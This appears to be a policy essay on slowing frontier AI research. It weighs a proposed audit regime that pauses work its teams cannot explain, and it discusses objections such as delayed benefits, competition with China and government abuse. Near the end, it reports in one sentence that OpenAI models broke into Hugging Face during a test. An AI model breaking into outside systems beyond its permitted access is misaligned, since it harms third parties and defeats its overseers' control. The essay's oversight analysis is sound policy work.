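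### Pausing work that people can't explain

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed making the pace of research depend on whether the people responsible understand it. An auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a new training method or a finished experiment, and question the team about it for perhaps 90 minutes. The team could use AI to find and display documents, but not to answer questions. They would get too little notice to learn the material beforehand.

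The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the reasons for the team's research decisions, and it must know the results well. It doesn't have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can. For each important point, at least one person must be able to answer questions.

If the team fails, it must stop developing that piece of work. The company must also suspend the release, including for internal use, of any system that depends on that work until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. Failing would not count against anyone in a performance review.

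Auditors would check only a sample of a company's work. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance is still 58%. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that the company has lost control of its research, though it is enough to pause one piece of work.

The proposal has a clear exit condition and doesn't require a baseline, an index or a forecast. It also tests directly for a problem that researchers already describe. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Audits could begin before anyone had shown that progress had sped up, because wrongly failing a project would usually delay only that project.

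Even if a team explained its work perfectly, it could still produce a dangerous model, because the audits don't require anyone to explain the model's inner workings. Auditors would need as much expertise as the researchers, and few people with that expertise are available. If the audits worked, they would also limit research to the speed at which people can understand it, which would be a major drawback if the agents' work was sound.

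### Objections to slowing down

The most obvious downside of pacing AI research is that benefits such as new medicines would arrive later. IFP replies that moving compute to customers would spread the benefits of existing AI, and that paced research might still go much faster than today's. This is persuasive for anything current models can do, but it doesn't help a patient whose treatment depends on a model that hasn't been built. Fist and Khan, who led IFP's report, concede with colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. The delay is a good reason to require strong evidence before a long slowdown, but it is a weak objection to reporting or security duties.

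Rivals may also carry on when one company pauses. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that when OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same. A national law would solve this problem among American companies, but not with China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. By that estimate, the United States could slow down for about a year at most before losing its lead, unless there were an international agreement. Slowing down might even protect the lead if companies used the time to improve security, since China could otherwise steal their best models.

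An international agreement would need ways to check what other countries' chips are doing. Fist and colleagues write that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on that technology. They warn that without it, pacing could mean a complete pause. OpenAI has promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and to work with other companies on voluntary standards in the meantime.

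A government with the power to slow research could also use it against a company it disliked. The Commerce Department showed in June that it can single out one developer, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The AI Futures Project prefers a risk ceiling but considers it the easiest rule to abuse, because an assessor's bias is hard to prove. A compute share that applies equally to every frontier company leaves less room for favouritism, and anyone who sees the records can check it. This is a strong reason to accept it even though it is a cruder rule. Expiry dates and access to the courts would help too, but a government determined to punish a company could still do a lot of damage before a judge ruled.

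A doubled pace of research might also matter less than it seems, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. The speed of AI's effects may depend more on that adjustment than on capability. Daily life could then change slowly even while models improved quickly, and a duty to slow down might target the wrong thing. On this view, governments should prioritise institutional reform and society's resilience.

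The case for resilience is convincing, because better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics are worth having at any pace of progress. Governments don't need a trigger to start building them, and IFP recommends the same investments. The argument about slow adoption applies well to jobs and public services, which change only when organisations do, but less well to dangers inside an AI company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them.
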